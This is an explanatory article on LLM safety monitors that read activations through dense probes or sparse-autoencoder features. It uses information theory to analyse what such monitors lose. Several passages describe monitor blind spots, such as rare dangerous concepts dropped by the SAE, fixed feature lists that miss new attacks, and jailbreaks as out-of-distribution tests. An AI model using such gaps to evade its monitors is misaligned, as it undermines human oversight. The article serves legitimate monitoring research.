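# How much safety monitors lose when they read only a few features of a model's internals

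## What does a monitor read when it reads only a few features?

Companies that run large language models also run monitors, which raise an alarm when a user asks for something dangerous or the model misbehaves. Many monitors read the conversation as text, usually by having another language model judge it. A cheaper kind reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces its answer. The model computes those numbers anyway, so reading them adds almost nothing to the cost. Google DeepMind uses monitors of this kind in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy similar to that of a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

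A model produces thousands of internal numbers for every word, and nobody can make sense of them by looking. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce them to a short list of features, each with a meaning that a person can name, such as "security flaw in code". A monitor that uses this list lets people see what set off an alarm, but the list leaves out part of what the model computed, possibly including information the monitor needs.

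### The activation and the dense probe

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The activation is this vector for one token at one layer, so at each layer a text yields a table with one row per token. Monitors usually read a single layer. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), for example, read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

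A single entry of the activation means little by itself. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and the model's weights along with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Meaning tends to lie along directions that cut across many entries, and a dense probe looks for one such direction. It is a linear classifier: from labelled examples it learns a weight for every entry of the activation, and its score is the weighted sum. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe averages that sum over the *n* tokens of a text:

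$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j, \qquad \text{alarm if } \sigma(f+b) > \tau$$

Here *x_j* is the activation at token *j*, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a learned constant, σ maps the score into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the alarm threshold. The probe can use any information in the activation that a weighted sum can extract. However, a human reviewer can't learn from the weights why the probe gave a particular score, because there are several thousand of them and they apply to meaningless entries.

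### How a sparse autoencoder makes the short list

Single neurons make poor features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with some overlap between directions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

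A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, it consists of two equations:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

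$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder (the first equation) subtracts a learned offset from the activation *x* and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary. The TopK rule keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction, a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, then adds up the results and the offset to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimizes the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. Older SAEs zeroed only negative values and added a penalty on the total size of *z*, so their designers had to tune the penalty to get few enough nonzero values. TopK lets designers set that number directly.

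Suppose four features receive the values 5.1, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rule keeps the two largest. It drops the feature at 0.4 even if the monitor needs it, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations in general, not to keep what is useful for the monitor's task.

The error vector, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. For each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. We can't tell from the FVU whether the missing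 variance bears on harmful requests or, if it does, whether a monitor would miss any of them.

### One text on its way to the alarm

The OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) gives realistic sizes. Its dictionary has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active on each token. A request to such a monitor might be 200 tokens long.

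On each token, the encoder scores all 512,000 features and sets all but about 64 to zero. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that this destroys some information. It removes the weakly active features and any part of the activation that no direction in the dictionary covers.

The monitor now has about 12,800 non-zero values spread over 200 tokens and must produce a single verdict, so it pools them. Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which gives one list of 512,000 entries, mostly zeros, with no record of position. The list doesn't show whether a feature was active once or throughout the text, or whether a "poison" feature and a "recipe" feature were active in the same sentence or far apart. The usual alternative is to read only the last token, in the hope that the model has gathered the relevant information there. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary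 Learning Features as Classifiers*, call both methods inherently lossy. Dense probes also have to merge tokens, so a performance gap between two monitors may come mostly from how they pool rather than from whether they read features.

Finally, the designer ranks the features by the absolute difference between their average value on harmful training examples and their average on harmless ones, and keeps those at the top. Tillman and Mossing keep about 1,000. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank features the same way but keep far fewer, often 16 or 128. Because this method scores each feature separately, it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. The designer also chooses the features only once, before deployment. If a new kind of attack later activates a feature outside the chosen set, the monitor will not register that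 activation, even though the SAE did.

A classifier that reads only *k* chosen features is a *k*-sparse probe, and *k* is easy to confuse with L0, the average number of features active on a token. L0 belongs to the SAE and governs how much of each activation survives encoding. The number *k* belongs to the monitor and governs how many dictionary entries it ever consults. Either can be the larger. Tillman and Mossing combine an L0 of 64 with a *k* of 1,000, so on any one token most of the features the monitor consults are at zero. Kantamneni and colleagues have an SAE with an L0 of 114 on which they build probes with a *k* of 8 or even 1, and there most of the active features go unread. (Gao and colleagues write *k* for the number of values that TopK keeps, which is L0 in the sense used here.)

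### Four readings and two losses

A classifier can tap this process at four points.

| Reading | What the classifier receives | What is already missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | Every entry of *x* | Nothing from this layer |
| Reconstruction | Every entry of *x̂* | The error vector |
| All features | Every entry of *z*, nearly all of them zero | The error vector |
| *k* chosen features | *k* entries of *z* | The error vector and every unchosen feature |

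Encoding loss is the fall in detection performance from a dense probe on the activation to a dense probe on the reconstruction. Selection loss is the further fall when the probe reads only *k* chosen features instead of all of them. A better SAE can reduce encoding loss, while reducing selection loss requires a larger *k* or a better choice of features. In a 2025 Google DeepMind study of harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on the activation, on the reconstruction and on a few features, which are the three kinds of probe needed to measure both losses.

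The two middle readings are close relatives. On a single token, the score of any linear probe on the reconstruction is

$$w^{\top}\hat{x} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)^{\top}z + w^{\top}b_{\text{pre}},$$

which is itself a weighted sum of feature values plus a constant. A probe on all features can therefore copy any probe on the reconstruction exactly, and can also learn rules that the reconstruction does not allow. But it has 512,000 weights to fit, often from a few thousand labelled examples, and may fit accidents of the sample. Where a study trained no probe on all features, the reconstruction probe has to stand in as the starting point for selection loss. Either loss can come out negative, since a classifier with less to read sometimes makes fewer mistakes on new texts.

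### Keeping score

Most studies measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't require an alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing readings but somewhat removed from how a monitor is used, since a working monitor needs a threshold.

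A deployed monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and nearly all the requests it reads are harmless. With a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate accounts for this. The tester sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of harmless texts trigger the alarm, then counts the share of harmful texts that do. This recall can be low even when AUROC is high. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical advice. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test sets the best probe caught only 43% of the serious cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

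Scores also depend on the choice of test texts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use inputs that differ in kind from the training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained monitors on short prompts and tested them on very long ones and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Tillman and Mossing trained monitors on English passages and tested them on other languages. Users and attackers continually use phrasings that no training set contains, so OOD results are the better guide to how well a monitor will work in deployment.

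### Why anyone accepts the loss

The main attraction of features is that people can inspect them. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and neuroscience, but also for backdoors in code, deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. They caution that a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie. Bricken and colleagues trained small decision trees on features to classify requests related to bioweapons. A simplified version of one tree uses only three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, how to turn something into an aerosol, and how to keep a pathogen viable. A biologist with no training in machine learning could read that rule and dispute it. However, the trees scored below an ordinary linear classifier on the same features.

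Feature names can be wrong. A language model usually supplies them. A researcher shows it texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and asks what the first group has in common. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989.

Readable features can also expose flaws in the training data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, a leading candidate seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their feature-based classifier treated requests for academic formatting as evidence that a prompt was harmless. They added such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, making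 three variants of each, and the classifier labelled almost all 900 variants harmless. The dense classifier also misclassified prompts with these phrases, so it had learned the same accidental pattern, but nobody could have seen that by inspecting its weights.

It is debatable how much this favours SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled, and that in another dataset AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop while human ones tended to end in a space. They then reached both findings with an ordinary probe, in the second case by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. Features make such checks more convenient, partly because public libraries of labelled features already exist. Features also separate patterns that a single probe direction would blend.

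Another reason to use an SAE is that it learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations, whereas a dense probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already thought of and collected examples of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the real strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, though they concede that other methods may be better at detecting known ones. People building a monitor might therefore use the dictionary to help decide what to watch for, even if they then use a dense probe to detect it.

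There was also a hope that monitors would work better if they read fewer features. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training set: noise, which does not carry over even to similar texts; spurious correlations, which hold for similar texts but fail on different ones; and the true signal, which holds for both. Enough data prevents a probe from learning noise. Spurious correlations are harder to eliminate, and a dense probe, with thousands of weights, can learn many faint ones. A probe with five or twenty features has much less capacity to do so. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence, and the dictionary has a clean feature for each, a sparse probe should select those features and keep working when the phrasing changes. But accidental patterns can also have strong features of their own, as the question-mark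 and formatting features show, so a small *k* does not by itself exclude them.

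## How much must any short code lose?

Better training can reduce encoding loss, but there may be a minimum loss that no training can eliminate. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study lossy compression, gives the smallest average error that any code of a given length could achieve, including codes that nobody knows how to build. An SAE counts as a code because its decoder can rebuild an approximate activation from the active features and their values.

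### Rate, distortion and mutual information

The rate of a code is its average length in bits. The distortion is the average error of whatever the decoder rebuilds, usually the squared error. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, show that the lowest rate at which the distortion can stay within a budget *D* is

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

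Here *X* is the original, *X̂* is the rebuilt version and *d* measures the error between them. *I*(*X*; *X̂*) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The minimum is over all ways of turning originals into rebuilt versions with an average error of at most *D*. A two-bit code can carry at most two bits about the original, so if every sufficiently accurate rebuilt version shares at least three bits with the original, no two-bit code is accurate enough. Codes can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but generally only by encoding long runs of inputs together. An SAE encodes each activation separately, which already puts it at a disadvantage.

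For a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², the function is simple:

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{if } D \le \sigma^2, \qquad R(D) = 0 \quad \text{if } D > \sigma^2$$

Each extra bit cuts the lowest possible squared error to a quarter. With one bit, the error is at best 0.25σ², or about 0.36σ² if the code handles each number separately. Zero error would take infinitely many bits. If the allowed squared error is at least as large as the variance, no bits are needed, because the decoder can guess the mean every time.

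### What the cheapest code leaves out

Now suppose that an activation consists of several independent, normally distributed components with different variances. The best code follows a rule known as reverse water-filling, which uses a threshold λ. The code gives each component whose variance exceeds λ just enough bits to reduce its error to λ. The other components get no bits, so their error equals their variance. We choose λ so that all the errors add up to *D*.

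For three components with variances 96, 3 and 1 and a distortion budget of 4, the level is 1.5, because 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.

| Variance of the component | Error after coding | Bits spent |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.5 | ½ log₂(96 / 1.5) = 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | ½ log₂(3 / 1.5) = 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total: 100 | 4 | 3.5 |

This code explains 96% of the variance but contains no information about the smallest component, so the decoder fills in the same value for it every time. If the model represents harmful intent in that component, a monitor that reads this code can only guess, however good its classifier is. The smallest component gets no bits until the total error falls below 3, which takes about 4.1 bits.

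A designer who cared about the smallest component could instead give 2.5 of the 3.5 bits to the largest component and 1 to the smallest. The explained variance would drop to 93.75%, but the error in the smallest component would fall from 1 to 0.25. This code would serve the monitor better despite its worse reconstruction score. A related theory, the information bottleneck, replaces squared error with information about a chosen target. Squared error can also overstate a loss. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech recording shifted slightly in time, which has a large squared error but sounds the same.

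The components of real activations are correlated. If the activations were normally distributed, the same rule would apply to their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by variance. But real activations aren't normally distributed, and an SAE doesn't minimize bits, so we shouldn't expect a real SAE to drop exactly the directions below some water level. The example shows only that a code can be very good by the standard of squared error and still lose something completely.

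The same thing happens with a yes-or-no concept. Suppose the concept is present on each token independently with probability *p*, and let the distortion *D* be the share of wrong answers. When *p* is below one half and *D* is at most *p*, the rate (the fewest bits needed per token) is *H*(*p*) − *H*(*D*), where *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. Perfectly recording a concept that is present on one token in 1,000 takes only about 0.011 bits per token. But if errors are allowed on 0.1% of tokens, the shortest code uses no bits and always answers "absent", which is right 99.9% of the time but useless as an alarm because it never detects the concept.

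### How much room a sparse code has

The code that an SAE produces has two parts: which features are active, and how strongly. Suppose 64 features out of a dictionary of 16,384 are active. Writing down 64 labels of 14 bits each would take 896 bits, but the order of the labels doesn't matter, which saves 296:

$$\log_2\binom{16384}{64} \approx 600 \text{ bits}$$

The code must also record the active features' magnitudes. An exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so the count depends on how finely one rounds. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) assumes 7 bits per magnitude for a typical SAE. At that precision, the 64 magnitudes add 448 bits and bring the total to about 1,050. A larger dictionary adds surprisingly few bits. Naming 64 active features in Tillman and Mossing's dictionary of about 512,000 takes about 920 bits.

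GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has activations with 768 entries. At 16 bits per entry, one activation takes 12,288 bits. A code of 1,050 bits therefore seems to lose more than nine-tenths of the activation.

A model's activations can take up far more storage than the information they contain requires. With the model's weights fixed, the text fully determines every activation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token takes at most 15.6 bits to write down, and a passage of 128 tokens takes at most 2,000. The activations for that passage occupy about 1.6 million bits at each layer, but the activations from all layers together can't contain more than 2,000 bits of information. Most of the storage holds a lengthy restatement of the text in a form that later layers can use.

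An SAE therefore loses information because its code is a sum of a few fixed directions and its training rewards only a small squared error, not because it has too few bits. At 1,050 bits per token, the code has room for the whole passage more than sixty times over.

Engineers can make the code much shorter if they are free to choose another form. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, compressed the activations passing between two devices, one running the first part of a model and the other running the rest. When they split GPT-2 Small after its third block, 150 bits per token were enough to match the uncompressed model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next token. Their training objective covers both the code and the network that produces the activations, so an unmodified GPT-2 might need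 more bits. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so the code could lose a distinction that matters only in rare, dangerous requests without visibly changing it.

De Andrade and colleagues also found that activations from deeper layers needed more bits for the same perplexity. They attribute this to the limits of a code of fixed design, which models deeper activations less well because their distribution is more complicated. The extra bits can't be new information about the input, since processing can't add any. The number of bits that a practical code uses therefore depends on the code as well as on the information.

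### What sparsity alone can achieve

The restriction to a few dictionary directions has a floor of its own. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, derive one for a signal with *N* dimensions that is pure noise, normally distributed with the same variance σ² in every direction. If a code rebuilds the signal from the best *K* entries of any dictionary of size *M*, the average squared error per dimension is at least

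$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\binom{M}{K}^{-2/(N-K)}\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^{K/(N-K)}$$

This holds for every dictionary of that size, even if the *K* values have unlimited precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. For these numbers and *N* = 768, the formula predicts that at least about 20% of the variance will be unexplained, but the actual SAE leaves only 7% unexplained.

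The SAE can do better than the floor because activations, unlike pure noise, have variance concentrated in some directions and patterns that recur. A sparse code exploits these regularities and tends to reconstruct badly the parts of the activation that lack them.

A good sparse reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) shows that every signal has a good sparse approximation if the dictionary grows exponentially with the signal's dimension. The method starts with the dictionary entry that best fits the signal, then repeatedly adds the entry that best fits the remaining error. Each step shrinks the error by the same factor, whether or not the signal had any structure.

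### Why L0 is only a stand-in for rate

SAE researchers usually report L0 as the measure of how short the code is. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting bits instead. They apply the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest description among those that are accurate enough. Ignoring any knowledge of how often each feature is active, they estimate the length for a dictionary of size *M* as

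$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M),$$

where *B* is the number of bits per value. The GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 would then be 1, the lowest value at which the code carries any information. But identifying the entry would take about 2,000 bits, so the code would be longer than the ordinary SAE's. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but its own formula adds 7 and 1,999, which gives about 2,006.) So two SAEs with the same L0 can have quite different rates if their dictionaries differ in size.

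L0 can even fall while the code gets longer. Suppose two independent concepts are each present 20% of the time. A dictionary with one feature per concept has an L0 of 0.4, and recording the two features takes 1.44 bits on average. Another dictionary could have three features: one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. No two of these are active at once, so L0 falls to 0.36, but recording all three takes 1.51 bits on average if each is coded separately. A training method that rewards low L0 favours the second dictionary, although it uses more bits to describe the same thing. If the two concepts occurred together often enough, the combined feature would save bits as well as lower L0.

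Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs that all had the same reconstruction error. In narrow dictionaries with many active features, most of the bits encoded the features' values, and the features were small fragments of digits. In very wide dictionaries, most of the bits identified which features were active, and the features resembled whole memorized digits. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The experiment shows that lowering L0 doesn't automatically produce better features, but it doesn't show that the shortest code for a language model would suit a safety monitor.

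A low L0 can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. In toy experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, gave an SAE the correct features but allowed too few of them to be active. It reconstructed its inputs worse than an SAE whose features blended correlated concepts, so training for reconstruction would move an SAE away from the correct features.

### The activation is already compressed

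The full activation isn't a perfect record either, because in superposition the overlapping concept directions interfere with one another. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure how far this goes. They run an SAE on many inputs and compute each feature's share *p_i* of the total activation strength. From the shares they get a number of "effective features", which they divide by the number of neurons *N*:

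$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If ψ is above 1, Bereska and colleagues regard the layer as too compressed to avoid interference. In toy networks, where the right answer is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. Shannon's result concerns bits, so the step from entropy to a number of neurons is more an analogy than a theorem, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure mainly for comparisons.

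This interference also affects a dense probe, so comparing a feature-based monitor with the probe measures only the loss beyond the probe's own.

The measure also gives little weight to rare features. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, about 21,000 SAE features were active at some point, but the number of effective features was 5,600. If 100 features have equal shares, *F* is 100, and adding one that accounts for 0.01% of the total raises *F* by only about 0.06. This makes sense for measuring how a network uses its capacity on average, but the added feature might be the only one relevant to a safety monitor.

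### The price of pure features

People who build monitors from features want each feature to stand for one concept, so that they can read the alarm. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask what this purity costs. In their model, an activation is a sum of concept directions, and each concept is either present or absent:

$$x = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell\, v_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \in \{0, 1\}$$

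The rate is again L0, the average number of active features, rather than a number of bits. The distortion is the average squared error. The third quantity, polysemanticity, measures how much the features mix concepts. For each feature, Mencattini and colleagues subtract from 1 the squared cosine between its direction and the nearest concept direction, then average the results over the dictionary. A feature that points along a single concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

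Their most general result needs no assumptions about the data. Requiring purer features can never lower the smallest rate at which an SAE stays within a given distortion limit, or the smallest distortion it can achieve at a given rate. This is because a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of those can't beat the best of the full set. Both minimums may still stay the same.

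To calculate the loss, they make the model much simpler. All concept directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The SAE has no bias terms. Each feature reads and writes a plain sum of whole concepts, so the reconstruction is itself a set of concepts. They also assume that a pure SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and they prove that using different directions would not do better.

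Suppose now that the concepts in a set *S* are present, and that a pure SAE reports only some of them, the set *Ŝ*. Each reported concept takes one active feature. Each missing concept adds exactly 1 to the squared error, because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The error is therefore |*S*| − |*Ŝ*|, and averaging over the data gives

$$\text{distortion} + \text{rate} = \text{expected number of active concepts}$$

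If four concepts are each present 20% of the time, the expected number present at once is 0.8. An SAE with room for three pure features must leave one concept out. Whichever concept it omits, its rate is 0.6 and its distortion is 0.2, which add up to 0.8. The identity doesn't require the concepts to be independent.

The choice starts to matter when the probabilities differ. Let them be 0.5, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, which also add up to 0.8.

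| Probability of the omitted concept | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.701 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.799 |

Omitting a concept increases the reconstruction error by exactly the concept's probability, so omitting the rarest concept increases it least. An SAE without that concept would miss only an eighth of one percent of the total squared length of the activations, and its reconstruction score would look nearly perfect. The rarest concept would still be the best one to omit if we added a moderate penalty on the number of active features.

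The toy model suggests that an SAE trained on ordinary text might omit the concepts a safety monitor most needs, because dangerous behaviour is rare in such text. Mencattini and colleagues don't draw this inference, and it depends on all concepts having the same length. If lengths differed, the loss from omitting a concept would be its probability times its squared length. Omitting a concept present on one token in 1,000 but ten times as long as the others would then lose as much as omitting one of ordinary length present on a tenth of all tokens. A model may well represent some rare but important concepts strongly, so only tests on real dictionaries can settle whether the dictionaries omit them.

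### Why mixing can pay

An SAE can use fewer features by omitting a concept or by merging two that often occur together. Suppose the SAE has room for two features. Concepts A and B occur together on 10% of tokens, A without B on 3%, B without A on 4%, and C on 20%.

The best pure dictionary keeps B and C and omits A, with a distortion of 0.13 and a rate of 0.34. Suppose the feature for B is replaced with one that is active only when A and B are both present and that writes both directions. The SAE then misses A on 3% of tokens and B on 4%, so the distortion falls to 0.07, and the rate falls to 0.30. By the identity, a pure SAE with a distortion of 0.07 or less would need a rate of at least 0.40, and in this example it would also need a third feature.

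The paper's inequalities imply that this merged dictionary beats the pure one whenever A is present in more than half of the cases where B is. Mencattini and colleagues show that frequent joint occurrence is enough to cause mixing, which earlier accounts had blamed on correlation between concepts. Even statistically independent concepts can occur together often if both are common. The researchers conclude that changing the training data may improve purity more than changing the architecture.

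Merging helps a monitor detect A, since the merged feature responds on 10 of every 13 tokens that contain A, whereas the pure dictionary had no feature for A. But the merged feature stays inactive when B appears alone, and a reviewer who sees it active can't tell which of the two concepts the monitor was meant to catch. Real encoders also perform worse than this description suggests. A feature computed as a plain weighted sum, with no bias term, would respond weakly to either concept alone.

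The general pattern still holds without the strict assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, too few for all the concept directions to be perpendicular. Penalizing mixing more heavily worsened the achievable tradeoff between rate and distortion.

For real activations, nobody has the true list of concepts, so nobody can calculate how mixed a real SAE's features are. Researchers use substitute measures instead, and Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of them on SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They reasoned that if one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, a faithful measure should score its features as more mixed. On TopK SAEs, the best measure, which tests how well a few features classify text, got the order wrong in 35% of such pairs, while a measure that relies on a language model to explain features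 got it wrong in 89%. On an older type of SAE, the first measure was wrong in 71% of pairs.

Mencattini and colleagues blame the measures for the reversed pairs. However, their theorem concerns the purest possible SAE within each budget, and ordinary training doesn't search for that SAE. The pairs may therefore reflect how the SAEs were trained, and the measures may be better than they look.

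## When does lost detail cost the monitor a detection?

A monitor only has to decide whether a text is harmful, and a yes-or-no answer takes at most one bit, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the activation. To find out what a monitor loses, we have to measure information about the label rather than error in the reconstructed activation.

### Features can't add information

Let *Y* be the label (harmful or harmless), *X* the activation and *Z* the features. The SAE computes *Z* from *X* without seeing *Y*, so anyone who knows *X* learns nothing more about *Y* from *Z*. We can split the information that *X* and *Z* together provide about *Y* in two ways:

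$$I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

The vertical bar means "given". The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is what *Z* adds for someone who already knows *X*, which here is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X\mid Z) \le I(Y;X),$$

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data-processing inequality. No choice of dictionary, pooling rule or feature list can get round it.

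The subtracted term is the exact loss, meaning the information about the label that the activation holds beyond what the features provide. It can be zero even when the SAE discards a great deal. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) describes two kinds of factor that a code can leave out: nuisances, which are unrelated to the label, and redundant factors, which are related to it but add nothing once we know some other factor. In photographs of cows and camels, a green background suggests a cow, but someone who can see the animal's shape doesn't need the background. Similarly, a general trace of "chemistry" in an activation adds little if a feature already shows that the user wants to make nerve gas.

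A detail that is unrelated to the label by itself can still help a monitor detect harm. Suppose one direction contains a harm signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second direction is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise. A method that ranks features one at a time would discard the second direction.

### A code made for the label

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for the shortest code that keeps the information about a chosen target. One of their examples is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording but keeps all the words, so it is an excellent code for someone who cares only about the words. In general, the best code *X̃* minimizes

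$$I(\tilde X;X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X;Y)$$

The first term is the information the code keeps about the activation, and the second is the information it keeps about the label. The number β sets the weight on the second term. When β is zero, the best code treats all activations alike, and as β grows, it makes finer distinctions.

In ordinary rate-distortion theory, somebody has to choose the error measure in advance, which Tishby and colleagues call "an arbitrary feature selection". In the bottleneck, the error measure follows from the label. The cost of giving activation *x* the codeword *x̃* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

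$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid\tilde x)}$$

If half of the activations sharing a codeword are harmful, assigning that codeword to an activation that is 90% likely to be harmful loses 0.53 bits of information about harm. No such information is lost for an activation that is 50% likely to be harmful, however far it is from the others. Squared error increases with that distance whether or not the distance has anything to do with harm.

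An SAE doesn't solve this problem, because its training doesn't use *Y*. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a bottleneck trained to reconstruct its own input is an autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues also interpret SAE training as a bottleneck that trades reconstruction error against the total strength of the features. In that bottleneck, each detail of the activation counts as relevant in proportion to its squared size.

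Training on the label instead would defeat the purpose of the dictionary, which is to provide features that people can inspect. For a single label, an ideal code needs only one number, the probability that the text is harmful. That number contains everything the activation reveals about the label, but it is just a classifier's score. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) lists several compromises that use labels to train a dictionary, including one that ties each labelled concept to a designated feature.

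### When the encoder doesn't know the target

Indirect rate-distortion theory covers cases in which we encode one thing to learn about another. In *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022) describe a source with a hidden state *S* and an observation *X*, where the encoder has access only to *X*. For example, a video is an observation, and the action it shows is the hidden state. A computer can often recognize the action from a tiny fraction of the bits that a human viewer would need. For a monitor, the activation is the observation and harmfulness is the hidden state.

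If the encoder knows how the state relates to the observation, this reduces to an ordinary compression problem. The encoder can't see the true error about the state, so it uses the average error given what it does see:

$$\hat d(x,\hat s) = \sum_s p(s\mid x)\, d(s,\hat s)$$

If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the expected loss from encoding an activation as "harmless" is the probability that it is harmful. Alternatively, the decoder can output a probability for each answer, with the loss being the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The problem then becomes the information bottleneck, as *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) mentions.

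An SAE's encoder is trained without reference to what a monitor will later estimate from its features. *Compress-and-Estimate and the Shannon Risk* (Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith, 2016) analyses encoders of this kind, which compress their data as well as possible without using the later target. Suppose the target is the mean of many normally distributed measurements and the code has one bit per measurement. Such an encoder may then need up to 5/3 times as many measurements to reach a given accuracy. An encoder designed for the target would average the measurements first and use all its bits to encode the average, with practically no loss.

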